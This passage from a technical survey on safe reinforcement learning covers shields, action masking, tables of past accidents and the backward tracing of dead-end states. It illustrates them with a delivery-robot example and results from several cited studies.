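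With a single agent, only ShieldPPO reliably reached the best policy, and it did so quickly. CPO settled more slowly on a fairly good one. PPO-Lagrangian and WCSAC ended up with negative returns, and WCSAC almost never moved at either setting. Ordinary PPO also stopped moving in most runs, though it found the best policy in some. Every method except ShieldPPO repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. WCSAC had the lowest mistake rate of all because staying in place kept it out of the lava.

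Leaving the small rewards aside, an agent that ignores the layout code does better to stand still once 1% of its walks would end in lava, because the expected return from walking is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, slightly below zero. With lava in 6% of episodes, mostly on the best route, the agents were probably well past that point. Shperberg and colleagues suspect that PPO kept repeating its mistakes, received the penalty each time and learned to avoid moving in general. ShieldPPO receives the penalty only once for each forbidden pair, so penalties soon become rare and the network can learn the way to the goal.

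In a second experiment, ten agents learned at the same time, each with its own sequence of layouts. With a shared table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables and made fewer mistakes as a group. Without any table, they did not reach even a fairly good policy. The tenfold speedup is roughly what one would expect if finding the forbidden pairs takes most of the time and the ten agents search for them together.

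Sharing also lowers the maximum number of accidents. In the building with 50 forbidden pairs, ten robots with separate tables could have 500 accidents between them. A common table brings this back down to 50, plus any repeats before a new entry reaches the other robots. The robots must be alike, because entries from a wheeled robot would wrongly block a tracked one that can climb stairs.

In the third experiment, a single agent had one of three corners as its goal, and each tile had a 0.5% chance of being lava. ShieldPPO reached the best policy after 30,000 steps on average and 50,000 at worst, while agents trained with any of the other methods learned to stand still. This is the clearest evidence for recording dangers separately from a task's values, because every entry remained useful when the goal changed.

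All three results come from one toy domain that suits an exact table unusually well. The agents received correct labels, and the design ruled out generalisation, so methods that can generalise gained no advantage from that ability. The table prevents repeated mistakes by construction, so the returns are more informative than the absence of such mistakes. Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022) then moved to simulated highway driving in *A Rule-Based Shield*. Exact matches are too rare there for a table to work, so they replaced the stored pairs with general rules.

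### Learning from a rejected action

A block keeps the agent safe at that moment, but the agent also has to learn something from it. The simplest shield rejects the action and leaves the agent where it is. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, point out that to a Q-learning agent this looks as if nothing had happened. The reward is 0 and the next state equals the current one, so the learning target for the rejected action becomes

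$$Q(s, a_{\text{rejected}}) = 0 + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s,a').$$

If the best action at the top of the stairs is worth 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent learns that driving over the edge is worth 9.9. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, the value is 9.99. A network's estimates can easily be too imprecise to distinguish such close values, and then the agent wastes time repeatedly proposing the move and having it rejected.

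Seurin and colleagues added a term to the training objective, the frontier loss, that pushes the value of a rejected action below the value of every allowed action by a margin $m$:

$$Q(s, a_{\text{rejected}}) \le \min_{a \text{ allowed}} Q(s,a) - m.$$

The loss is positive only when the network violates this inequality. The experiments used rewards from 0 to 1 and $m = 0.1$. A second network predicted which actions were allowed in each state, but an agent with a forbidden-state memory could look them up instead, counting every state-action pair that has not yet caused an accident as allowed.

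One test of the method used a maze whose rooms come in five colours. The agent has 15 actions, only three of which work in rooms of any given colour. An ordinary deep Q-network reached the exit 20% of the time, usually because it mastered one room and then kept trying rejected actions in the next. With the frontier loss, the agent tried far fewer rejected actions and learned to solve the maze. In a text adventure with 46 possible commands, the ordinary agent solved the game in about half the runs, and the frontier loss helped there too.

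Hiding forbidden actions from the agent before it chooses prevents these wasted attempts, but in Q-learning the designer also has to apply the mask when computing the learning target. The target for the previous move includes the highest action value in the next state, and Krasowski and colleagues restrict that maximum to allowed actions. Suppose the network still assigns 12 to driving off the top step, while the best allowed action there is worth 5. Without the restriction, the robot learns to value the top of the stairs at 12 and keeps returning there, although the shield always stops it from driving off.

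### Learning from a replaced action

Some shields replace a forbidden action with a different one. For example, a shield might make a robot turn left when it proposes to drive forward. The learner can then record that it drove forward and received the reward from turning left, with or without a penalty subtracted. It can instead record that it turned left, or store both that record and the penalized one.

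*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action that the shield chose, which is the one the robot carried out. However, Krasowski and colleagues compared all four kinds of record on a simulated drone, averaging over five learning algorithms with ten runs each. They found that recording the replacement made learning worse when the shield replaced forbidden actions with random safe ones. The effect was particularly strong with PPO, which assumes that the actions in its data come from its current policy, an assumption that the shield's actions violate.

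Recording the agent's own proposal with a constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and it outperformed the average agent trained without a shield. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the replacement action only with algorithms that can learn from actions they did not choose, such as Q-learning. ShieldPPO uses PPO, which is not such an algorithm, so following the overview article's advice would be risky if ShieldPPO's table replaced actions.

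They also compared three ways of changing the action. Replacement did better on average than masking, and better than projection, which picks the closest safe action to the one proposed. All three prevented every violation, whereas agents without a shield still had some after training had settled. The comparison is weak evidence of how well masking works with a table of forbidden pairs, because the drone's masking method had to fit a continuous range of actions into a box. Krasowski and colleagues found masking easy to build and effective for a short list of separate actions.

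The safety check in these experiments was complete from the start, but a table of accidents grows as the agent learns. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a learning algorithm that converges without a shield also converges with one, provided the shield stays fixed. Each new table entry changes the shield, which slightly changes the learning problem. In a finite environment, the table eventually stops growing and the convergence result applies from then on, unless the operator keeps deleting old entries.

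### What a mask does to the network

A single update shows how a mask affects learning. A policy network gives each action a score $l_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a_i) = e^{l_i} / \sum_j e^{l_j}$. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which four actions have equal scores and therefore a probability of 0.25 each. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The update then changes the scores in the proportions +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

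If the third action is forbidden, the program replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100 million, before applying the softmax. This gives the same probabilities as dividing by $Z$: 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. The update becomes +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The masked action's score doesn't change, so the agent wastes no effort on that action but also learns nothing about it.

The update must use the masked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón tried choosing actions with the mask but computing the update without it. This made the policy change abruptly between updates, and on their largest map the agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% when the update also used the mask.

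The test used µRTS, a simplified strategy game in which the agent gathers resources. For every command, the agent must select a unit by its position on the map. Usually only two positions are valid, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. Some agents had a mask that hid invalid positions, while others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid command. The table gives the average return at the end of training. A return of about 40 counts as solving the task.

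| Map size | Best of the four penalties | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

On the larger maps, most of the penalised agents learned to avoid nearly all invalid commands but still collected almost nothing, much like the agents that stood still in LavaGrid. A larger penalty did not help. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains language models to play chess from a list of permitted moves, shows that in theory, as the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives forbidden moves zero probability, as a mask would. But a learner facing enormous penalties may never reach that policy.

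### When a penalty spreads to safe states

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem with training without a mask. Suppose the robot has a button for calling the lift that works only at the lift door. While the robot practises in the corridors, each useless press lowers the button's score. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so the score also drops at the lift door, which the robot has not yet reached. When the robot gets there, it hardly ever presses the button.

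They prove a bound for a simplified network with fixed features. Let $n$ be the number of actions, and let $s^*$ be a state the agent has not visited, where action $a$ is valid. After $T$ updates,

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n},$$

where $K_T$ adds up the downward pushes that reach $s^*$ from the visited states. The bound requires that $a$ is worse than some valid action wherever the agent has been, and that the network represents $s^*$ in a way that overlaps with those places. Rewarding the agent for randomness keeps the probability above a floor but does not remove the effect.

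In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the agent can only go down to the next level at a staircase. Without a mask, the probability that an agent on a staircase would go down started at 1/43, or about 2.3%, and fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames, giving a $K_T$ of at least 5.4. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability was between 50% and 100%. The final scores for the largest network were much closer, at 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, so the lack of a mask mainly slowed learning.

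It is unclear how much of this applies to a forbidden-state memory. In Craftax and µRTS, most actions are invalid in most states, while a table of accidents forbids a few actions in a few states. The delivery robot drives forward safely thousands of times for every attempt at the stairs, and those successes should outweigh any penalty that spreads from the stairs to other places. The risk is greater for actions the robot rarely uses, or if it spends its early training next to the stairs and becomes less likely to drive forward anywhere.

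A mask avoids this problem, but the agent comes to depend on the mask. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed it after training, the Craftax score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. In a simple corridor task that the agents had nearly solved, returns fell from 0.9–1.0 to 0.1–0.3. Training with the mask had never required the network to distinguish states where an action was valid from states where it wasn't, and its internal representations of the two remained nearly alike. Huang and Ontañón saw a milder decline in µRTS, where agents without their mask kept 43% to 84% of their return.

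If the table is removed, a robot trained with it may therefore be more dangerous than one that learned from penalties, because its network was never trained to avoid the stairs. Zabounidis and colleagues reduced this dependence on the table by also training the network to predict which actions were valid. Using those predictions in place of the true mask, the largest network scored 43.2 in Craftax, almost as much as the agent trained without a mask.

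## Tracing an accident back to the decision to forbid

ShieldPPO relies on a correct label for the action that caused each catastrophe, which is often not the last action before the crash. Shperberg and colleagues give the example of a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to the accident. Forbidding the last action is useless there because the agent's mistake was entering the chain.

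In a five-state example, the delivery robot starts in $s_0$, at the top of a ramp that ends at the stairs. Going left is safe, and going right leads to $s_1$, the first cell of the ramp. In $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ the robot can steer left or right, but the ramp is too steep for its brakes and both actions take it to the next state. It crashes in $s_4$. Each action has the same result every time the robot takes it in a given state.

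Suppose the robot's policy favours going right in $s_0$, and the robot records only the last pair before each crash. The first crash might add "left in $s_3$" to the table, and the second "right in $s_3$". The table now rules out both actions in $s_3$, so the default policy takes over and the robot crashes a third time. Later crashes add nothing, because the last pair is always one of the two already in the table. The robot keeps crashing indefinitely because no entry ever forbids going right in $s_0$.

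### Working backwards through remembered moves

The remedy is to pass the blame backwards. A state is dead if every action in it is forbidden or may lead to a dead state, and any action that may lead to a dead state is then forbidden. To compute this, let $D_0$ be the set of catastrophic states and $F_0$ the pairs that are already forbidden. Then repeat two steps until nothing changes:

$$F_{k} = F_0 \cup \{(s,a) : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s' \in D_k\},$$

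$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{s : (s,a) \in F_k \text{ for every action } a \text{ in } s\}.$$

States in which an episode ends safely never count as dead. On the ramp, the calculation marks $s_3$, then $s_2$, then $s_1$ as dead, and forbids going right in $s_0$. It stops there because going left in $s_0$ is safe.

A robot that knew every transition could do all this after one crash, but a learning robot has only the transitions it remembers, so it cannot mark a state as dead until it has tried every action there. The table below follows a robot that steers left on the ramp unless its memory marks that move as forbidden.

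| Crash | Actions in $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ | State newly found dead | Pair newly forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left, left | none | left in $s_3$ |
| 2 | left, left, right | $s_3$ | right in $s_3$, left in $s_2$ |
| 3 | left, right, either | $s_2$ | right in $s_2$, left in $s_1$ |
| 4 | right, either, either | $s_1$ | right in $s_1$, right in $s_0$ |

The robot never enters the ramp again after the fourth crash. This is the slowest case. If the robot steers the other way in all three states on its second run, it has tried every action after two crashes. A robot that chooses at random among the allowed actions needs two crashes with probability 1/4, three with probability 5/8 and four with probability 1/8.

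More actions make this worse. With $k$ actions in each of $L$ doomed states, the robot crashes at least $k$ times and at most $1 + L(k-1)$ times, because after the first crash it tries at least one new action on the way to each later one. With four possible moves per cell, it would crash between four and ten times on the same ramp.

If the label correctly identifies the cause, taking the action "right" in $s_0$, the agent crashes only once. Shperberg and colleagues suggest two ways to get this label: run a simulator backwards from the accident to a point where it was still avoidable, or have experts investigate, as they do after aviation accidents. A fear radius needs no investigation, but because it uses a fixed number of steps, it cannot identify where the chain leading to the accident begins.

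An investigator can find the point of no return without examining every step. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) study robots that can get stuck in irreversible states, for example by pushing an object off a table. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search works. It checks whether the middle state of the episode is reversible, then repeats the check on the half that contains the change. On the ramp this takes two questions, about $s_2$ and $s_1$, and an episode of 1,000 moves takes about ten.

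Xie and colleagues used these labels to train a robot to avoid such states and to ask for help when stuck. On simulated object-manipulation tasks, the robot needed only about 100 interventions in three million steps. The same search works for dead ends because a robot in one cannot get back to a safe state. It can fail if the investigator checks whether the risk of a crash exceeds a threshold, because that risk can rise above the threshold, fall below it and rise again.

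### When harm is only probable

The words "may lead" make the backward calculation very strict. Suppose the robot has better brakes, which stop it with probability 0.9 in $s_1$, 0.6 in $s_2$ and 0.3 in $s_3$, and it rolls on to the next cell whenever they fail. All three cells still count as dead, because the brakes might fail in each. If every move in the building carried a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, every cell in it would count as dead.

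The probabilistic version replaces "dead or not" with the smallest achievable probability of harm. Let $h(s,a)$ be the probability that the robot eventually has a catastrophe if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then chooses as safely as possible:

$$h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, H(s'), \qquad H(s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \text{ is a catastrophe,}\\ 0 & \text{if the episode ends safely in } s',\\ \min_{a'} h(s',a') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

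The memory forbids an action when $h(s,a)$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. Braking is the safest choice in every cell of the ramp, and if the robot always brakes, the probability of a crash is 0.7 from $s_3$, 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 from $s_2$ and 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028 from $s_1$. With $\theta = 0.25$, the robot may enter the ramp but must not drive on from $s_1$ to $s_2$. With $\theta = 0.01$, it may not enter at all. A threshold just above zero reproduces the strict calculation, and a threshold of 1 forbids only actions that make a crash certain.

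The threshold applies to one decision in one episode, so the risks it permits add up. A robot that enters the ramp and brakes immediately on every delivery has a 94% chance of crashing at least once in 100 deliveries.

The term "dead end" comes from *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019). It means a state from which a bad ending is certain, which corresponds to a threshold of 1. The agent receives a signal when it reaches the bad ending but not when it enters the dead end, which may happen much earlier, as Fatemi and colleagues note in their slides. They learn the probability of harm as a second value function, with a reward of −1 for a bad ending, 0 otherwise and no discounting. Its best value for a state-action pair is $-h(s,a)$.

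Fatemi and colleagues then cap the policy at $\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 - h(s,a)$ instead of setting a threshold. This bans an action only if harm is certain. If an action ends badly half the time, the agent may still choose it with probability 0.5, which gives a 25% chance of harm at each visit. That is too high for a robot near stairs, but the 2019 paper was mainly about wasted exploration. When dead ends are common and rewards are far away, an agent exploring at random spends most of its time in runs that can no longer succeed.

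### Weakly forbidden states in supervisory control

Control engineers have a much older version of the same idea. In the supervisory control theory of Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham, from the 1980s, events move a system from one state to another. A supervisor watches the system and has to keep it out of forbidden states. It can disable some events but not others, such as a motor breaking down.

Disabling only the events that lead directly into a forbidden state would fail, as on the ramp, because the supervisor may be unable to prevent those events. In *Supervisor Synthesis for Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation*, Ru, Cabasino and colleagues (2012) call a state weakly forbidden if it is forbidden or if events the supervisor cannot prevent may lead from it to a forbidden state. They find these states by tracing uncontrollable events backward from the forbidden ones. If driving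 onto the ramp is controllable and rolling down it is not, every cell of the ramp is weakly forbidden.

The supervisor then disables an event only if it could take the system into a weakly forbidden state. Such a supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning it keeps the system safe without restricting it more than necessary. If the system starts in a weakly forbidden state, no supervisor can guarantee safety.

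Harm may follow from a "weakly forbidden" state, as in the strict backward calculation, whereas it is certain to follow from a dead end as Fatemi and colleagues define it. The "impending forbidden" state in *Control of Safe Ordinary Petri Nets Using Unfolding* (Giua and Xie, 2005) is closer to a dead end, because from there the system inevitably reaches a forbidden state unless the supervisor stops it completely. The supervisor can always do this by disabling every event, but a stopped system does no work, so the supervisor must also keep the system out of impending forbidden states.

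Classic supervisors can only disable events, while a robot's controller can also apply the brakes. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) lets the supervisor force certain events, which then pre-empt the uncontrollable ones, and proves that a maximally permissive supervisor still exists. If braking always pre-empts rolling, the ramp is no longer weakly forbidden, and the supervisor can let the robot use it.

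The maximally permissive supervisor is a useful standard for judging a forbidden-state memory. If the robot identifies its states and crashes correctly, backward propagation never forbids anything this supervisor would allow, because each entry is based on observed transitions. The memory's only errors are then missing entries, which become fewer as the robot crashes more. The supervisor avoids these crashes because engineers give it a complete model beforehand.

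### Learning to recognise dead ends

Continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly, so a neural network has to estimate the probability of harm from examples of similar states. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, using the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. A medical dead end is a condition in which the patient will die whatever the doctors do.

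For each of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, one network estimated the smallest probability of death and a second estimated the chance that recovery was still reachable. In theory, a dead end has an estimated probability of death of 1 under every treatment, but the networks raised a red flag when the median estimate across treatments passed 0.25 and the second network's estimates also indicated high risk. Using the median limits the influence of extreme errors about treatments that doctors seldom used. A flag at 0.25 warns of high risk but does not show that death is certain.

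The method flagged 2.7% of the patients who died as being in a dead end up to 48 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because the test group had far more survivors (2,660) than deaths (282), these rates correspond to roughly eight correct flags and five false ones. Even the "correct" flags are uncertain, since nobody can test whether another treatment would have saved the patient. Fatemi and colleagues did not check the results at a second hospital or with clinicians, and they warn against using a flag to withhold treatment.

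Estimates of a state's danger also depend on the skill of the policy used to make them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the problem to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. An earlier method, Recovery RL, judged each state by how often the agent's current task policy would fail from it. A clumsy policy fails from many states where a better one would not, so the agent labels safe states as dead ends and then never practises in them.

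Zhang and colleagues instead train a separate recovery policy that only tries to stay safe, and judge states by how dangerous they are under that policy. They discount danger by a factor $\gamma$ per step and assume that a crash follows within $H$ steps of entering a dead end. If the recovery policy is perfect and nothing is random, safe states score 0 and dead ends score at least $\gamma^{H-1}$. On the original ramp, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 3$, the scores are 1 for $s_3$, 0.9 for $s_2$ and 0.81 for $s_1$. In $s_0$, going left scores 0 and going right scores 0.729, which is exactly the blocking threshold $\gamma^H$, so the method would block going right. An imperfect recovery policy brings back some of the beginner's mistake.

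A network that learns only from failures can also wrongly mark every state unsafe. This happened in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, where Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) trained one without discounting on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, although 23.6% of the test states were safe. In the equation for $h$, only endings have fixed values, and every other state takes its value from its successors. If a robot moves back and forth between two corridor cells forever, each cell takes its value from the other, so the equation holds whether both values are 0 or 1. Without safe endings in the data, the only fixed values come from failures, so nothing corrects an estimate that wrongly predicts failure.

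Fontanari and colleagues' own method adds such endings. It estimates the probability that the robot reaches a goal before it fails, and counts a state as safe if this is at least 0.99. In their tests, it was more accurate under random disturbances than a method that assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step. In a simple example with strong random noise, the worst-case method found no state outside the target from which success was possible.

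Fontanari and colleagues also used the estimated probability of success to switch the Hopper robot from its fast policy to a more cautious one when it neared danger. This raised the success rate from 90.8% to 97.2%. The estimate for the starting state was above 0.99, which implies a failure rate below 1%, but the robot still failed in 2.8% of runs. They attribute the gap to states that the fast policy visited but the training data did not cover.

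### Estimating what cannot be undone

Some methods steer the agent away from whatever it cannot undo, without defining a catastrophe. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describes a way to learn this from the order of events. A dropped glass is always whole before it is broken, whereas a rubber ball goes down and comes back up. The method takes pairs of events from the agent's experience, shuffles them and trains a network to predict which came first. If the network gives one order a very high probability, the method treats the change as irreversible. This training needs no labels, even for accidents.

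The agent can then either receive a penalty for irreversible actions or avoid them altogether. On Cart-Pole, even an agent that acted at random balanced the pole for the full 50,000 steps once a filter removed the irreversible actions, while standard agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000. But irreversible actions are not always harmful, and the delivery robot must take one whenever it hands over a document. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one irreversible push. A strict filter would make those levels unsolvable, whereas an agent with the penalty solved nearly all of them.

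The order of events reflects the agent's habits as well as the physics. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, point out that if an agent rarely goes back to a place, the network may label a perfectly reversible move as irreversible. They replace the network with a table $\Phi(s,a)$ that estimates how often the agent returns to $s$ within $K$ steps of taking action $a$:

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_\phi)\,\Phi(s,a) + \alpha_\phi\, y,$$

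where $y$ is 1 if the agent returned in time and 0 if it did not. This is simpler, but it still measures habits. A robot that always takes the long way home would mark its outward route as irreversible. And if staff carry the robot back upstairs soon after every fall, the table would count falling as reversible.

Sorstkins and colleagues report over 99.8% fewer falls in a small cliff-walking task. Their tests with individual components removed show that most of the gain came from another part of the method, which returns the agent to its previous state after a bad move. This is possible in simulators and some software, but a physical robot can't undo a fall down the stairs.

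Event order also fails to identify traps where nothing moves. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) give the example of an object that has fallen to the floor out of a robot's reach. Once it lies still, each moment looks like the one before, as it would if the object were resting safely on the table. To get labels that do not depend on event order, they save the state of a simulator, try a set of recovery routines from it and then restore it. They label a state irreversible only if every routine fails, and describe these labels as conservative. But recovery may still be possible when every routine fails, so any mistakes would tend to be recoverable states labeled irreversible.

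They also tested how much a good estimate helps. In a navigation task with a small trap, 63% of unprotected runs ended in the trap, and none did with a learned shield. With the largest trap, the learned shield only reduced the share from 93% to 91%, while a shield using the simulator's labels still prevented every case. In a second task, where a robot arm pushed a cube on a table, the learned model recognised coming falls almost perfectly. Yet in the hardest setting, about 95% of runs ended with the cube on the floor, whether the robot had no shield, the learned one or the one with perfect labels. In supervisory control terms, the system began in a weakly forbidden state, because the cube started near the edge, already sliding outwards, and the arm could not reach around to stop it.

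### Chance, delay and hidden causes

Chance can mislead an agent about which actions are dangerous. An action that causes a fall one time in 40 has a 47% chance of causing none in 30 tries, and an almost harmless action can cause a fall on the first try. Estimating $h$ well takes many trials. Fontanari and colleagues ran 4,000 simulations from each test state to decide whether its success probability reached 0.99, and up to 4.5% of states remained unclear. An agent that blocks an action after one accident gets no further trials of it. Its only evidence that the accident was bad luck would be the safe trials beforehand, so its memory would have to record those too.

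In methods that discount future outcomes, delay weakens the signal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain crash 100 steps away has a value of less than 0.00003, far too small to distinguish from the network's own errors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 0.37. Fatemi and colleagues avoid the problem by not discounting, which is possible because every patient's record ends in discharge or death. Backward propagation through a table also works over any distance, provided the stored states include the cause. If a robot skips its morning charge and loses power on a ramp in the afternoon, the table can link the two events only if battery charge is part of the state.

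If the state omits the cause of an accident, the memory can end up forbidding safe moves. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish $s_2$ on the ramp from an ordinary corridor cell. Marking $s_2$ as dead then also forbids every remembered move into that cell. If the cell is the only way out of the post room, the robot can no longer leave. Backward propagation spreads such an error further than a table of last actions would.

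Ru and colleagues deal with this by keeping a list of every state the system could be in, given what the supervisor has observed. The supervisor disables an event if it could lead to a weakly forbidden state from any state on the list. This method is safe and as permissive as the observations allow, but it blocks more events than a supervisor with full information would. Past commands can shorten the list. If two events trigger the same sensor and the supervisor had disabled one of them, the signal must have come from the other.

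In the sepsis study, another network built each patient's state from the history of measurements and the last treatment, so the state left out anything that nobody recorded. Doctors give stronger treatment to patients who look worse, so a treatment may seem to lead to a dead end because dying patients tend to receive it. Doctors sharply increased fluids and blood-pressure drugs four to eight hours before the first flag. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline, noting that survivors and non-survivors had looked very similar until then. But the doctors may have been responding to signs of decline that were not recorded.

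## Extending a stored mistake to states not yet seen

Exact tables and backward propagation are of little use with continuous measurements, which rarely repeat. If the delivery robot measures its position along the top step to the millimetre and its heading to a tenth of a degree, a step one metre wide has 3.6 million possible combinations, and one fall adds only one of them to the table.

An entry therefore has to cover nearby states too, and every way of extending it involves a tradeoff between blocking safe actions and allowing harmful ones.

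### Distance to stored accidents

The most direct extension is to forbid an action whenever the agent is close to a state where the same action caused an accident:

$$\sigma(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{if } d(s, s_i) \le \delta \text{ for some stored pair } (s_i, a).$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two states, and the designer chooses the radius $\delta$. With a radius of 10 cm, after one fall the robot also avoids positions up to 10 cm further along the step. But the entry also covers positions up to 10 cm further back, where the robot might have stopped in time.

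A designer can set the radius by measuring how severe the accident was. Suppose the robot falls whenever its front wheels pass the edge, and moving its starting point by one centimetre changes the wheels' final position by at most $L$ centimetres. If the wheels overshot the edge by $m$ centimetres in the stored fall, the robot would also fall from every state within $m/L$ centimetres of the stored one. With $L = 1$, an overshoot of 12 cm justifies a radius of 12 cm without any false blocks, and an overshoot of 1 cm justifies only 1 cm. If the robot records only that it fell, $m$ is unknown and the designer has to guess the radius.

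The distance also has to combine quantities with different units. If the robot measures position in metres and battery charge in percent, a five-point difference in charge outweighs the whole width of the stairs, and the entry stops matching as the battery drains. More measurements require more entries, and each entry requires an accident. If each entry covers a tenth of the range of every measurement, a danger described by two measurements takes up to 100 entries to cover, and one described by six takes up to a million.

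### A buffer of ways out

In *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021) also match states by similarity, but they store the actions that led out of danger. The designer supplies a danger measure from 0 (safe) to 1 (failure), based for example on the distance to the nearest obstacle or the tilt of an object. States at 0.5 or above count as dangerous. Whenever a single action takes the agent from a dangerous state to one below 0.5, the algorithm adds the state's features, the action and the reward to a "safety buffer".

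After each episode, the algorithm uses k-means clustering to sort the buffer into groups of similar states. K-means places a chosen number of centres and assigns each entry to the nearest one. When the agent is in danger again, the algorithm looks up the group that matches the agent's current state. If that group contains the agent's proposed action, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the group's stored action with the highest reward.

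Hsu and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks with several learning algorithms, including trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard method with no built-in safety mechanism. The table gives the number of failures during training as a share of the highest total for each task.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with safety buffer | Intrinsic Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal past traps | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
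| Push a box past traps | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Evade moving traps | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Push a tall block without toppling it | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Turn a pen in a robot hand | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Turn an egg without crushing it | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The buffer reduced failures in every task, by between 44% and 94%. Intrinsic Fear had even fewer failures in three tasks, but it earned the lowest reward of all the methods in the task of driving to a goal. Hsu and colleagues attribute the low reward to its fixed fear radius, which treats every state shortly before a failure as if failure always followed.

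Hsu and colleagues settled on the square root of the number of buffer entries as the number of groups, so 10,000 entries form 100 groups. When they used the tenth root instead, which gives two or three groups for the same buffer, the failure rate was the highest of all settings in five of the six tasks. With so few groups, very different situations end up together, so a robot with stairs on its right may copy an action that once saved it from stairs on its left. A brute-force search of the buffer did about as well as the square-root setting, so the clustering mainly saves time.

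An agent in danger may take only actions that have worked before, so the buffer also blocks good actions that are untried there. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer evaluates actions only one step ahead. If an escape takes five moves, only the last one brings the danger below 0.5, so the buffer keeps that move and loses the four that made it possible.

### Training a classifier on the record

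A classifier replaces the comparison with individual entries by a function learned from all of them, as the fear model does for states. Shperberg and colleagues propose one for state-action pairs. Its output $\hat\sigma_\theta(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the action is safe, and training chooses the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\notin\mathcal{T}}\left[\log \hat\sigma_\theta(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{T}}\left[\log\left(1-\hat\sigma_\theta(s,a)\right)\right],$$

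where $\mathcal{T}$ is the table of past mistakes. The left-hand term pushes the estimate up for pairs outside the table, and the right-hand term pushes it down for pairs inside.

The classifier stays the same size however many accidents the agent has, and it can recognise dangers the agent has never met. But training labels pairs outside the table as safe, including forbidden pairs the agent hasn't discovered yet. The classifier can also get a stored accident wrong, and the agent may then repeat it many times, because the network gives the same output for the same input until someone retrains it.

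How often such errors happen depends on the task. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured them for a hazard critic, a network trained on recorded episodes to estimate the worst violation still to come if the agent takes a given action and then acts as safely as possible. At each step the agent generates 16 candidate actions, keeps those the critic classifies as safe and takes the one with the highest expected reward. The researchers compared the critic's classification of each executed action with what happened in the rest of the episode.

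| Simulated task | Unsafe steps classified as safe | Safe steps classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| AntVelocity | no violations occurred | 9.2% |
| SwimmerVelocity | no violations occurred | 20.3% |

If a shield refused every flagged action, the right-hand column would be its rate of false blocks. Because most steps were safe, false alarms outnumbered correct alarms. On DroneRun, the published rates imply that about three in four warnings were wrong.

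The missed dangers probably look worse here than they would on randomly chosen actions. The agent avoids actions that the critic recognises as dangerous, so mostly hard cases remain in the sample. A step also counts as unsafe if a violation happens later in the episode, even if the agent made its mistake long after that step. Despite these errors, the agent stayed within its harm budget on every task in the benchmark. A ban on repeat violations would leave no room for the missed dangers that a budget allows.

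Keswani and colleagues also trained the system on only the safest fifth of the recorded episodes, which contain few examples of harm. The resulting system caused no violations on the three tasks tested. Its return fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper but hardly changed on HalfCheetah. Part of the drop may come from having less data overall.

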